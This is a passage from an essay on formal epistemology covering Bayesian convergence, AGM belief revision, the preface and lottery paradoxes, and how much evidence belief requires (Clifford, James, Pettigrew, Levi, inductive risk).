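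If two players build the series of birds by taking turns to add a finite run of any length, the second player can make the ornithologist fail whatever the first player does. Mathematicians call a set of series "typical" when the second player can force the result into it in this way, so Belot concludes that an open-minded Bayesian typically fails at this question. Yet by Lévy's theorem, she must assign a combined probability of 0 to all the series on which she fails.

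Belot objects that the Bayesian is not allowed to think she *might* fail. A sensible person could adopt the best method she can find and still suspect that it will fail. Belot doesn't blame the Bayesian for failing, since no other method solves the problem either.

Bayesians might dismiss the series on which she fails as far-fetched, like the demon who hides Lewis's cat. Belot replies that nothing in them deceives her, because every observation is correct and she eventually rules out every false account of the series. Bayesians might also forbid open-minded priors for such questions. But someone watching Saturn's tumbling moon Hyperion may wonder whether its motion will ever repeat. Under that rule, she would have to hold that some finite set of observations would settle the matter for good, which seems a strange requirement.

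Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, answers that most of the worry disappears if we take convergence to be about large but finite numbers of observations. The well example supports his answer. If the woman runs a working kit 20 times, the chance that she ends up thinking the wrong answer more likely is below 0.3 per cent, whether or not the water is safe. This figure depends on how the kit works and on her prior of 0.90, so it isn't merely her own opinion that she will succeed. Observing ravens, however many, gives no similar assurance about whether the white ones will run out. Zaffora Blando's results also support Huttegger's answer. She identifies several classes of questions, all close to being continuous in a mathematical sense, for which success is typical in Belot's sense as well as probable. She also finds that success is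 not typical for some sufficiently complex questions.

In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga (2016) would give up countable additivity, which the convergence theorems usually assume. It requires that, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive claims, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Bruno de Finetti had already objected to it with the example of a fair lottery that has a ticket for every whole number. Each ticket must have probability 0, so the probabilities add up to 0, even though one ticket is certain to win. A Bayesian who drops the assumption can accept that she might fail to converge, so Belot's argument doesn't apply to her.

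Gong and colleagues (2021) found that the "modest" credences that Elga and others proposed can be deceptive, meaning that they converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, which is worse than never settling. It is also unclear what other guarantees Bayesians lose by dropping countable additivity. In 2021 Michael Nielsen published a theorem about when they can keep a strong guarantee called almost-uniform convergence. A person with this guarantee can set aside some possible sequences of observations, with a total probability as small as she likes. For any level of accuracy, she can then name a number of observations that is enough to reach it in all the remaining sequences.

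In *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) showed that Nielsen's theorem is false because his two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They constructed credences that meet both conditions and converge to the truth with probability 1 but lack the stronger guarantee. They also proved that some credences without countable additivity do have it. A Bayesian who follows Elga can therefore sometimes keep the stronger guarantee, but nobody yet has a complete account of when.

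## Whether admitting and revising errors makes a reasoner inconsistent

After an adverse test, the woman with the well lowered her credence that the water was safe. She had nothing to retract, because both her old credence and her new one were reasonable on the evidence she had at the time. Someone with full beliefs who follows the evidence will sometimes deny what they used to assert. If they are honest about their record, they will also admit that some of what they assert now is probably false. A critic might accuse them of contradicting themselves in both cases. The accusation fails against people who change their minds. It is harder to answer for people who say they have made mistakes they cannot find, and philosophers still disagree about how to do so.

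### Changing a belief without contradicting oneself

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how to change full beliefs, which philosophers and computer scientists now call AGM after their initials. They represented a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. Nobody works out everything that follows from their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Levi therefore proposed that the set contains whatever a person is committed to believing, whether or not they have thought of it.

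AGM distinguishes three operations on such a set.

*Expansion* adds a claim, with everything that follows from it and the old beliefs, and removes nothing.

*Contraction* gives up a claim, along with enough others that it no longer follows from what is left.

*Revision* adds a claim and gives up whatever has to go to keep the beliefs consistent.

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, illustrates them with a swan. A birdwatcher has caught a bird in a trap, and before she looks at it closely she believes four things:

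- All European swans are white.
- The bird in the trap is a swan.
- The bird in the trap comes from Sweden.
- Sweden is part of Europe.

It follows that the bird is white. Then she sees that the bird is black. If she adds this to her beliefs, they cannot all be true, so she has to give up at least one of the four, but logic does not determine which. She could conclude that some European swans are not white, that the bird is not a swan, or that it escaped from a collection of Australian black swans and never lived in Sweden. She could even decide that Sweden is not in Europe. If she gives up the generalisation about swans, she still has to choose how much of it to keep. She might still believe that all European swans except this one are white, or only that the exceptions are all Swedish.

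AGM breaks her revision into two steps. First she contracts her beliefs by giving up the denial of the new claim, and then she expands them by adding the claim. If K stands for her old beliefs and A for the new claim, then

K revised by A = (K contracted by not-A) expanded by A.

Logicians call this the Levi identity. In the example, she first gives up the belief that the bird is not black. That belief follows from the other four, so she must also drop one of them, say the generalisation about swans. Then she adds that the bird is black.

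Her beliefs are consistent throughout. Before she looked, they could all have been true together, although at least one was false. The first step only removes beliefs, and if a set of claims could all be true together, so could any part of it. The second step adds the belief that the bird is black. This would create an inconsistency only if the remaining beliefs implied that the bird is not black, and she has just made sure that they don't. Like the traveller who saw the notice at the station, she never held the old belief and the new one at the same time.

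The order of the steps matters because removing the mistaken belief before adding the new claim avoids an inconsistent stage in between. In practice, people often notice the black bird first and look for the mistaken belief afterwards, so their beliefs are inconsistent until they find it. AGM has no useful description of someone in that condition. By the usual rules of logic, everything follows from an inconsistent set, so Gärdenfors notes that the theory allows only one such set, which contains every sentence in the language. The two-step recipe always gives a consistent result unless the new claim is impossible in itself, like the claim that 47 and 38 make 75.

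Consistency is a weak test of a revision, since the birdwatcher could pass it by deciding that Sweden is not in Europe. Gärdenfors proposes ranking beliefs by their "epistemic entrenchment", roughly how much a person relies on them in inquiry and planning, and giving up the least entrenched. One rule for the ranking is that if one claim entails another, the second must be at least as entrenched as the first, because a person could not give up the second and keep the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that laws of nature should usually be more entrenched than single facts, since they explain more. Following that advice, the birdwatcher might suspect that the bird is an escaped Australian swan before she gives up her generalisation.

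In *Belief Revision*, a critique of AGM, Friedman and Halpern object that a list of beliefs does not contain this ranking. Two birdwatchers might both believe that a bird is a swan and that it comes from Sweden, and then learn that one of these beliefs is false. If one birdwatcher saw the bird's neck clearly and the other read the ring on its leg, they should revise differently, although their beliefs and their new information are the same. AGM therefore needs to describe how firmly people hold their beliefs as well as what they believe.

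Friedman and Halpern also question the rule that a person always accepts the new claim. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't abandon her belief after one trial, though she may after several. A defender of AGM can fairly answer that the theory applies only once she has accepted the new claim, but then the theory leaves out the decision most people find hard, which is whether to accept the claim.

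### What minimal change costs

The guiding idea of AGM is that people should keep as many of their old beliefs as they can, because information is valuable. This is sensible in moderation, but some ways of keeping old beliefs are harmful.

The recovery postulate says that if a person gives up a claim and then adds it again, she gets all her old beliefs back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. By the recovery postulate, she should now believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter. She gave up as little as possible the first time, so she kept the belief that *if* Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter, even though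 her only reason for believing this was the novel. Gärdenfors shows that the two-step recipe produces acceptable revisions without this postulate.

A more serious problem arises when people revise their beliefs repeatedly. In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) study minimal revision, a rule that changes a person's outlook as little as possible each time. The person ranks possible situations by how plausible she finds them, and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. When she learns something, she moves the most plausible situations that fit it to the top and keeps the rest in the same order.

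Their counterexample has three possible worlds and two possible observations. We can picture a woman who wants to know whether only robins, only wrens, or both visit her garden. She will see every kind of bird that visits, but no sighting can show her that a kind never comes.

If only one kind of bird visits, every bird she sees will also fit "both". So to end up believing the truth in those cases, she must start by ranking "only robins" and "only wrens" above "both". Now suppose that both visit. She sees a robin and concludes that only robins come. Then she sees a wren. Of the possibilities that fit a wren, she ranks "only wrens" highest, so she moves it to the top and believes it, even though she saw a robin the day before. When she next sees a robin, she switches back. She will never believe that both kinds visit, however many birds she sees, so no starting ranking lets her learn the truth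 in all three cases.

Her beliefs are consistent at every moment, but she goes wrong because she ignores what she learned earlier each time she changes them. She would succeed by conditioning, which here means ruling out every situation that conflicts with what she sees. Seeing a robin rules out "only wrens", seeing a wren rules out "only robins", and "both" is left.

She would also succeed by lexicographic revision, moving *all* the situations that fit the observation above all those that don't, without crossing any out. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023), in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, restate a theorem that people using either of these rules, with a suitable starting ranking, can solve every problem that any method can solve in the limit, while people using minimal revision can't solve them all.

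Minimal revision still works for many problems. Baccini and colleagues prove that it succeeds whenever some finite set of observations would settle the question for good, whichever answer is true, provided the learner begins by treating all the possibilities as equally plausible. It therefore works when there are finitely many possibilities and people can observe that something is absent as well as that it is present. If a reliable warden could tell the woman that wrens never visit her garden, she could use minimal revision safely.

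But the warden has to be reliable. Suppose he sometimes makes mistakes but later corrects them all. In fact only robins visit, and the woman starts by treating four possibilities as equally plausible: robins, wrens, both or neither. The warden reports that wrens visit, then that robins do not, then that robins do after all, and from then on he says only that wrens do not visit. By minimal revision, she ends with "only robins" and "neither" tied as the most plausible. She never decides whether robins visit, although his last report on robins was correct.

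Conditioning is worse in this case because his first false report makes her permanently rule out the truth. With lexicographic revision, she recovers from every mistake he corrects. Someone whose observations may be wrong is therefore better off being willing to change their beliefs a great deal while ruling nothing out, which is much the same advice as Cromwell's rule.

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk also compared the rules by computer on small random problems with about five possible situations and only true observations. Conditioning found the true situation in 94 to 98 per cent of trials, lexicographic revision in 97 to 99 per cent and minimal revision in 77 to 82 per cent. Some of the problems could not be solved by any method, which accounts for the failures of conditioning and lexicographic revision. Minimal revision did noticeably worse because it is too cautious, but it still usually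 worked.

Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, classifies revision rules by the states of belief that people can reach with them. Someone who revises lexicographically can reverse her ranking of two situations, but once she has ranked one above the other, she can never return to treating them as equally plausible. If she discovers that she had no reason to rank either higher, she needs another rule.

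### The author who expects mistakes

Suppose an author writes a history book and believes every claim in it. Readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, and she has no reason to think she has become more careful, so she writes in the preface that this book contains mistakes too. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, pointed out that she seems to be reasoning well, but that her beliefs cannot all be true, because if every claim in the book is true, the preface is wrong.

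Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so her statement in the preface has about a 95 per cent chance of being true. On average, such a book would contain three false claims.

Fallibilism alone does not create this problem, since it allows that all 300 claims are true. Makinson separates his paradox from an older puzzle about people who say they believe there is a train at 10.15 but could be wrong. The author in his paradox goes further and says that something in her book *is* wrong. But a fallibilist who knows her own record will find it hard to avoid saying the same.

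Olin (2002), in *The preface paradox, fallibility and probability*, distinguishes inconsistency from contradiction, in which one statement denies another. "Pierre is a politician", "All politicians sometimes lie" and "Pierre never lies" are inconsistent, but no two of them contradict each other. The preface author's beliefs are inconsistent in the same way. She has 301 beliefs, counting the one in the preface, and if the claims in the book are logically independent, she could remove any one of the 301 and the rest could all be true. She therefore can't find her mistake by looking for two beliefs that contradict each other.

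Makinson tentatively suggested that each of her beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. On that view, she would have to change the set to make it rational, but it is hard to see how. If she drops a claim at random, it will almost certainly be a true one, and the other 299 will probably still contain a mistake. To have a better than even chance that everything left is true, she would have to cut the book to 68 claims. If she drops the preface instead, she ignores good evidence about her own reliability.

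Following AGM would be even worse for her. To accept the preface by the two-step recipe, she must first give up the belief that all 300 claims are true together. By Gärdenfors's rule, a claim survives this step only if it is more entrenched than the least entrenched claim in the book. If she is equally attached to all 300, she has to give up every one of them. The theory works well when a particular fact conflicts with a few beliefs, as it did for the birdwatcher, but badly when the evidence shows only that there is a mistake somewhere.

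A Bayesian has no such difficulty, because credences of 0.99 in each claim and 0.95 in the preface obey the rules of probability. Some philosophers take this as a reason to do without full belief. But people do believe things outright, and the difference between outright belief and high credence affects how they feel and act, as a comparison with lotteries helps to show.

### How the lottery differs

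Henry Kyburg described a similar paradox in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. If that is enough for belief, a person should believe of every ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win.

The two paradoxes are similar, but the lottery paradox is easier to resolve. The author's 300 claims have about a 5 per cent chance of all being true, whereas one of the 1,000 claims about the tickets must be false. The author also consulted a separate source for each claim, so finding one true doesn't make the others any more or less likely. The only evidence about a lottery ticket is the number of tickets, and learning that one has lost makes each of the others slightly more likely to win.

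Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, argues that a high probability of this merely statistical kind is not enough for full belief. He imagines that all but one of the prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, and that your Uncle Vic was in the yard. With enough prisoners, the numbers make Vic's guilt more probable than would a letter from your reliable Aunt Agnes saying that she saw him do it. Yet it seems reasonable to blame Vic on the basis of the letter, but not on the basis of the numbers. Similarly, someone who thinks it very likely that a friend has died may fear it, but she grieves only when she believes it. So full belief plays a role in blame and grief that credence alone does not.

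If Littlejohn is right, a lottery player can avoid inconsistency by being very confident that any given ticket will lose without believing it outright. The author cannot do the same, because her claims rest on documents and witnesses, as does most of what anyone knows about history. If she refused to believe those claims, she would also have to refuse to believe almost everything she had ever read.

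### Believing each claim without believing them all together

A critic needs the conjunction principle to derive an outright contradiction from the author's beliefs. Under this principle, if it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe that both are true. If the author applied it 299 times, she would come to believe that all 300 claims are true together, which she denies in the preface.

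Kyburg and David Christensen have both rejected the principle, and in 1970 Kyburg called the attachment to it "conjunctivitis". Small risks of error add up, and this supports their view, because the author can reasonably believe each of the 300 claims while disbelieving that all of them are true.

Giving up the principle means she never has to believe a contradiction, but her 301 beliefs are still inconsistent, because they can't all be true. So anyone who solves the paradox this way must also accept that rational people can have inconsistent beliefs.

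Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, explains why accepting inconsistency is worrying. A valid argument shows that nobody can consistently believe its premises and deny its conclusion. If inconsistency is sometimes acceptable, a person who dislikes the conclusion might accept the premises and deny it anyway. Everything also follows from inconsistent premises. Suppose someone believes both that the last train leaves at 22:40 and that it does not. From the first belief it follows that either the train leaves at 22:40 or the moon is made of cheese. The second belief rules out the first option, so the moon is made of cheese.

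Probability theory resolves both worries. In a valid argument, the chance that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false. If the author draws a conclusion from five of her claims, each with a 1 per cent risk of being false, it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being true, so she can't reasonably dismiss it. If she needs all 300 claims, the risks add up to 300 per cent, and the argument gives her no assurance that the conclusion is true. Valid arguments therefore give strong support when they have a few secure premises, and that support weakens gradually as more uncertain premises are added.

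The same rule prevents her from concluding that the moon is made of cheese. If a set of premises is inconsistent, at least one of them must be false, so their risks add up to at least 100 per cent. The risks of the author's beliefs add up to 305 per cent, including the 5 per cent risk that the preface is wrong. If she accepts a conclusion only when the total risk is small, she will never accept one that depends on an inconsistent set of premises. She can tolerate an inconsistency spread over 301 beliefs, but not a direct contradiction, such as believing that the train both does and does not leave at 22:40.

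Makinson later moved in this direction. In the abstract of *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he describes conjunction as unreliable in uncertain reasoning but partly defends it as a "lossy" rule. He also accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and proposes to work out when a person may reasonably keep them.

### Whether it can be rational to know that one is inconsistent

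Inconsistent beliefs are certain to include a false one, which is an obvious reason to avoid them. Richard Foley showed with a game that this reason is not decisive. As Clarke presents it, ten cups sit on a table, and nine of them cover a pea. A player says whether each cup covers a pea, and wins a dollar for each correct answer and loses a dollar for each wrong one.

If she says "pea" every time, she is sure to be wrong once, and she wins eight dollars. Her answers are inconsistent with what she knows about the cups. To be consistent, and to have any chance of a perfect score, she would have to say that one of the cups is empty. She would have a one in ten chance of picking the right cup and winning ten dollars. Otherwise she would be wrong twice and win only six, so on average she would win $6.40. Even if the rules allowed her to pass on one cup, she would average only $7.20.

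Clarke calls avoiding guaranteed error a shallow reason for consistency, and thinks respect for valid arguments is a deeper one. But when a valid argument has only a few secure premises, their small risks of error add up to at most a small risk that the conclusion is false. This already explains why people should respect such arguments, without requiring all their beliefs to be consistent.

Littlejohn defends holding inconsistent beliefs with the example of a visitors' book. Each guest writes a fact in it, and the last guest writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. All the guests are trustworthy. The host would be dogmatic to refuse to believe the last guest, since he is as reliable as the others. She has no reason to believe some of the earlier entries over others, and believing nothing in the book would be far too sceptical. She cannot believe every entry except the false one,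 because she doesn't know which it is. Littlejohn concludes that she may believe everything in the book, knowing that it cannot all be true.

He then gives another example, in which a woman receives 100 letters from different relatives, each reporting a death and each with a 95 per cent chance of being accurate. She should expect about five to be mistaken, and the chance that all are accurate is below 1 per cent. Still, it seems reasonable for her to believe each letter and to grieve. Now a reliable source tells her that exactly one of the letters is mistaken. This raises each letter's chance of being accurate from 95 to 99 per cent, yet someone who insists on consistency must say that she can no longer believe them all. It would be strange if she could believe the letters while she expected five mistakes, but had to stop on learning that there was only one.

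This argument is strong, but it depends on a particular view of belief. Someone who thinks a high enough probability always justifies full belief will say the woman should have believed that some letter was mistaken even before she heard the news. On that view, she was already inconsistent, and rational people are inconsistent even more often than Littlejohn supposes. To reject his argument entirely, a defender of consistency would have to say that she was wrong to believe all 100 letters in the first place, which would rule out most of what people learn from one another.

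Littlejohn does set a limit. If a person expects a set of similar beliefs to contain more errors than truths, she should not hold any of them.

Martin Smith argues for the other side, using a case about looters. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, and the till shows that only one of them paid. Smith thinks a court must not convict any of them on this evidence. If it may convict one, it may convict them all, which would amount to deliberately convicting an innocent person. By the same reasoning, someone who believes every entry in the visitors' book is deliberately believing something false.

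Littlejohn answers that knowing that a particular person is innocent differs from knowing that somebody in a group is innocent. He thinks we should often carry out a series of convictions even though we know it will include an innocent person. He is surely right about courts. The judges of a large country convict thousands of people a year on good evidence, and they know that some of those people are innocent. They should keep holding trials, but they have a reason to allow appeals. Similarly, the author's preface gives her no reason to withdraw any particular claim, but it gives her a reason to check the claims she can and to welcome corrections.

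### Attempts to keep consistency

Some philosophers think the author in the preface paradox isn't inconsistent. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that the paradox wrongly assumes that all of a person's beliefs belong to a single system. In his example, he gets an email saying that afternoon classes are cancelled because of severe weather. He walks to the gym, finds it closed, and realizes he had known all along that the weather would close the gym too, but hadn't used that belief. On this view, people keep their beliefs in separate compartments and consult different ones for different purposes.

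Lai applies this to a historian called Anna and concludes that her rational beliefs are consistent whether or not they form a unified system. If her beliefs are fragmented, the demand for consistency does not apply to her, because it assumes a unified system, so we have no basis for calling her inconsistent. If her beliefs are unified, she has every claim in the book and all her evidence in view at once. In that case, Lai argues, she has no good reason to say that the book contains a mistake, just as it would be absurd to say so about a two-sentence book that she remembered perfectly.

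Neither half of the argument is convincing. If a rule does not apply to Anna, she may be free of blame for breaking it, but her beliefs are still inconsistent in the sense meant here, because they cannot all be true. A perfect memory for her sources would not remove the risk of error either. If each claim has a 1 per cent chance of being false, a book of two claims has a 98 per cent chance of being entirely right, but a book of 300 has a much lower chance. Lai worries that if she allows for evidence she has never seen, she will become a sceptic who can't even believe that the room she has just left still has furniture in it. But a 1 per cent risk need not stop her believing any single claim, and matters only when she considers hundreds of them together.

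Fragmentation may still explain how people live with inconsistency. Anna rarely needs all 300 claims at once. When she answers a question about the Berlin Wall, she uses a few of them, and when she writes her preface, she uses what she knows about her record.

Clarke defends consistency differently, by appealing to context. He imagines a historian, Jennifer, who has given a series of lectures. A Professor Socrates accuses her of arrogance, arguing that since she has made many claims and retracts none, she must think she has made no mistakes. Clarke finds the accusation absurd. Jennifer can reasonably reply that she never said whether all her claims are correct, and that if she had, she would have said that she had surely made some errors. In Clarke's view, her beliefs do not conflict, because the possibilities she means to rule out when she makes a historical claim differ from those she considers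 when she writes a preface. This resembles Lewis's idea that people properly ignore some possibilities in one conversation and attend to them in another.

The accusation is certainly absurd, but someone who tolerates inconsistency can explain why. Socrates moves from accepting each of Jennifer's claims to accepting all of them together, and she is right to reject that step. In her reply, she also says both that she doesn't want to retract any claim and that she must be wrong about something. If she can think both at once, a change of context doesn't separate the two thoughts.

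### What could replace consistency

If rational people can have inconsistent beliefs, they still need some standard that excludes bad combinations. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson proposed one in 2015. They count a person's errors by adding the falsehoods she believes to the truths she disbelieves. They call her judgements coherent unless another set of judgements about the same claims would contain no more errors in any possible case and fewer in at least one.

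A traveller holds three beliefs about the last train: that it leaves at 22:15, at 22:40 and at 23:00. At most one of them is true, so she makes at least two errors. If she disbelieved all three, she would make at most one. She can work this out without a timetable, so her beliefs are incoherent.

The author passes the test because any change to her judgements would add errors in some possible case. Suppose she changes some judgements but still believes at least one of her 300 historical claims. If that claim is the only false one, every judgement she changed was right, so she has added errors. If she instead changes her mind about all 300, she goes from one error to at least 299 in any case where exactly one claim is false. Her beliefs are therefore coherent, although they are inconsistent. Consistent beliefs always pass too, because in some possible case they contain no errors, and any other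 judgements would do worse in that case.

The test is too lenient in one respect. Someone who believes both that the train leaves at 22:40 and that it does not makes exactly one error whatever happens. If she switched to disbelieving one of the two, she would make either no errors or two, so no change is sure to reduce her errors, and she passes. Easwaran and Fitelson also consider a stricter requirement that she fails. It must be possible to assign probabilities so that every claim a person believes has a probability above one half and every claim she disbelieves has one below. A claim and its denial can't both be above one half, because their probabilities add up to 1. The author meets this requirement easily, with 0.99 for each claim in the book and 0.95 for the preface.

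Even the stricter requirement concerns only how her beliefs fit together. It does not require her evidence to support the probabilities she assigns, so an author who had invented all 300 claims could satisfy it as well as one who had researched them carefully.

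## How strong evidence must be to adopt a belief or give it up

To reason well, the history book's author needs enough evidence for each claim, as well as beliefs that fit together. She also has to know when contrary evidence is strong enough to make her give a claim up.

### Clifford's rule and James's two commands

The best-known strict answer is Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), which describes a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and others have suggested that it may not be seaworthy. He stifles his doubts by recalling how many storms it has survived, and comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. In Clifford's view, he would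 have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

Clifford concluded that it is always wrong, for anyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He applied this even to trivial beliefs because he thought that people who believe carelessly about small things lose the habit of testing what they hear, and that others learn they can lie to such people. He also held that someone who is too busy to study a question should not hold a belief about it.

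Clifford's standard is less severe than it sounds, because he didn't demand proof. He accepted that the sun contains hydrogen, based on bright lines in a spectroscope and the assumption that hydrogen behaves there as it does on earth. He also thought people must often act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak to justify belief, since acting is how they get better evidence. But he never said how much evidence is enough.

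William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that Clifford's rule serves only one of two aims. People want to believe truths as well as avoid errors, and someone who believed nothing would avoid every error but believe no truths. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. The ornithologist who never answers her question about ravens likewise avoids error only by giving up the chance of a right answer.

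James advised people to wait for evidence when little would be lost by waiting, and he thought this covered almost all of science. He claimed a right to believe ahead of the evidence only when the evidence cannot settle the matter and the choice is living (both options appeal to the person), forced (she cannot avoid choosing) and momentous (much depends on it). For example, a man who puts off proposing until he is certain that the woman is an angel loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

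Magnus (2020), in *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism*, separates two reasons for believing early that James's examples mix. Sometimes a belief helps to make itself true. A climber who has to leap across a gap is more likely to make it if she is confident. Suppose her chance of surviving is nine tenths of her confidence. If she is fully confident, she has a nine in ten chance of surviving. Her confidence exactly matches her chance only when both are zero, and then she is sure to die. She therefore has an excellent reason to be more confident than is accurate. But few beliefs work like this; the shipowner's confidence, for example, did nothing to keep his ship afloat.

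The other reason is that waiting risks missing a truth. Magnus gives the example of Barry Marshall, who suspected in the early 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The evidence was mixed, because ulcer patients often carried the bacterium but infected piglets stayed well. Marshall swallowed a vial of the bacteria and fell ill, and in 2005 he shared a Nobel Prize. Magnus argues that Marshall must have believed his hypothesis before he had sufficient evidence, since he was already recommending treatments based on it.

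Clifford has a good answer to this. Marshall could have acted the same way while thinking the hypothesis only fairly probable, because a successful experiment would greatly benefit him and patients. Clifford expressly allowed people to act on probabilities in order to get evidence. The case shows that scientists must sometimes act on unproven ideas, but not that they must believe them.

### A threshold for belief

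Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, turns James's two aims into a formula, building on work by Thomas Kelly, Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. Suppose that a true belief is worth R to someone, a false belief costs her W, and withholding belief is worth 0. If her evidence gives a claim the probability *r*, the expected value of believing it is

*r*R − (1 − *r*)W.

This is above 0, and so better than withholding, when *r*R is greater than (1 − *r*)W. Adding *r*W to both sides gives *r*(R + W) > W, so she should believe the claim when

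*r* > W / (R + W).

If R is 1 and W is 4, her threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. At a probability of 0.9, believing has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, while at 0.7 it is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. By the same reasoning, she should disbelieve the claim when its probability is below 0.2, and neither believe nor disbelieve it in between. Someone as afraid of error as Clifford might set W at 999 and believe only claims that are more than 99.9 per cent probable.

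Pettigrew agrees with James that reasonable people may weigh the two aims differently. Suppose two people know that an urn contains seven purple balls and three green ones, and that one ball will be drawn at random. Both put the chance of purple at 0.7. If R is 1 for both, but W is 2 for the first person and 4 for the second, their thresholds are about 0.67 and 0.8. The first should believe that the ball will be purple and the second should not, although neither has misjudged the evidence.

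There should be some limit on this freedom. If someone valued truths more than she minded errors, she could believe both a claim and its denial and be sure of a net gain, since the true belief would outweigh the false one. An earlier article, *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, notes that this problem disappears when W is greater than R, because believing both then brings a sure loss that withholding avoids. A reasonable person should therefore mind errors more than she values truths, which puts her threshold above one half. How far above is harder to settle. Pettigrew doubts that W = 1,000 would be reasonable but leaves the matter open.

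The formula has other weaknesses. In *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, Schwarz asks what these personal values are and how people could identify their own, except by looking at what they believe. He also points out that any threshold for belief leads to well-known problems, such as the lottery paradox.

In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, a review of the published book, Babic (2025) objects that people cannot choose their beliefs as they choose their actions, so they have no use for a rule for choosing them. This objection seems less damaging to the threshold, because a woman who can't help believing her ship is safe can still judge that her evidence falls short of her own standard and gather more.

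Babic's argument is a stronger challenge to Pettigrew's account of credences. When two people agree that the evidence makes a claim 0.7 probable, caring more about error gives neither of them a reason to hold a different credence, because 0.7 has the best expected accuracy on squared error and every other strictly proper measure. Pettigrew therefore applies attitudes to risk earlier, when a person picks her priors. Someone who cares a lot about how inaccurate she might be in the worst case should spread her credence evenly over all the possibilities. Someone who cares more about the best case may start with a high credence in almost anything.

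This makes some strange beliefs rational. A woman might start with high credence that a vaccine is part of a plot and that officials are hiding it. When the officials declare the vaccine safe, her credence hardly falls, because she expected them to say that. Pettigrew accepts that her credence may be rational, but argues that it would be immoral to act on it by destroying vaccine stocks. He compares her to a mountaineer roped to a more cautious friend. The mountaineer shouldn't choose the dangerous route for both of them just because he likes risks. Babic finds this sensible as far as it goes but wants Pettigrew to say more about what is wrong with the belief itself.

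Schwarz gives the example of someone on an unfamiliar island who sees 17 birds, all green. She should expect the next one to be green too. But if she had spread her credence evenly over every possible sequence of colours, she would learn nothing about the next bird from the first 17. Pettigrew would also let her, if she liked risk, start with priors that make a blue bird likely after 17 green ones. So people need standards for which evidence supports which claims, and these cannot come from attitudes to risk. This is a much bigger problem for Pettigrew's theory of priors than for the threshold, which applies only once people agree on how probable the evidence makes a claim.

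### Seeking information

In *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible*, Isaac Levi (2016) argues that James should have told people to seek information, rather than truth, and avoid error. A person could collect any number of truths without risk by believing that it will either rain tomorrow or not, that it will either snow or not, and so on, but she would learn nothing she wanted to know.

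Levi's inquirer starts with a question and a list of possible answers. She scores each conclusion she might draw by a weighted average of its probability and its informational value, which depends on how much it rules out. Suppose that slugs, caterpillars or rabbits are eating a gardener's lettuces, and her credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ruling out each suspect is worth one third. If she gives a weight of 0.6 to avoiding error and 0.4 to information, her scores are:

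| Conclusion | Probability | Information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slugs | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.63 |
| Slugs or caterpillars | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| No new conclusion | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |

She should rule out rabbits and leave the rest open. If she weighted the two aims equally, "slugs" would score higher, by 0.63 to 0.62. How much evidence she needs therefore depends on what she is asking, how much she wants an answer, and how much she fears error.

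This improves on James, since people do look for answers to particular questions. But Levi's full beliefs are certainties, so with equal weights the gardener would go from a credence of 0.6 in slugs to seeing no serious possibility of anything else. A fallibilist can accept that informative conclusions are worth some risk of error and still keep her credence at 0.6 while she puts out slug traps.

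### Whether the stakes should set the threshold

So far W has measured how bad it is to be wrong, regardless of the practical consequences. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that those consequences count too. No evidence proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that how strong it must be should depend on how serious a mistake would be. On his view, she should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

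In *James's Epistemology and the Will to Believe*, Hookway (2011) describes a shopper who remembers seeing lasagne in the pantry yesterday and so doesn't buy more. If he needed it for an important dinner, he would not claim to know from that memory that he had some. Hookway notes that one could keep Clifford's rule that belief requires sufficient evidence and add that how much is sufficient depends on the situation, though James did not take this approach.

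If scientists consider the consequences of accepting a hypothesis, they might believe what suits them. Magnus answers this worry with a distinction by the philosopher Heather Douglas. Scientists may consider what would follow from accepting a hypothesis if it were true and if it were false, but they must not accept it because they want it to be true. A drug company would lose money if its drug were poisonous, but that is no reason to think the drug is harmless.

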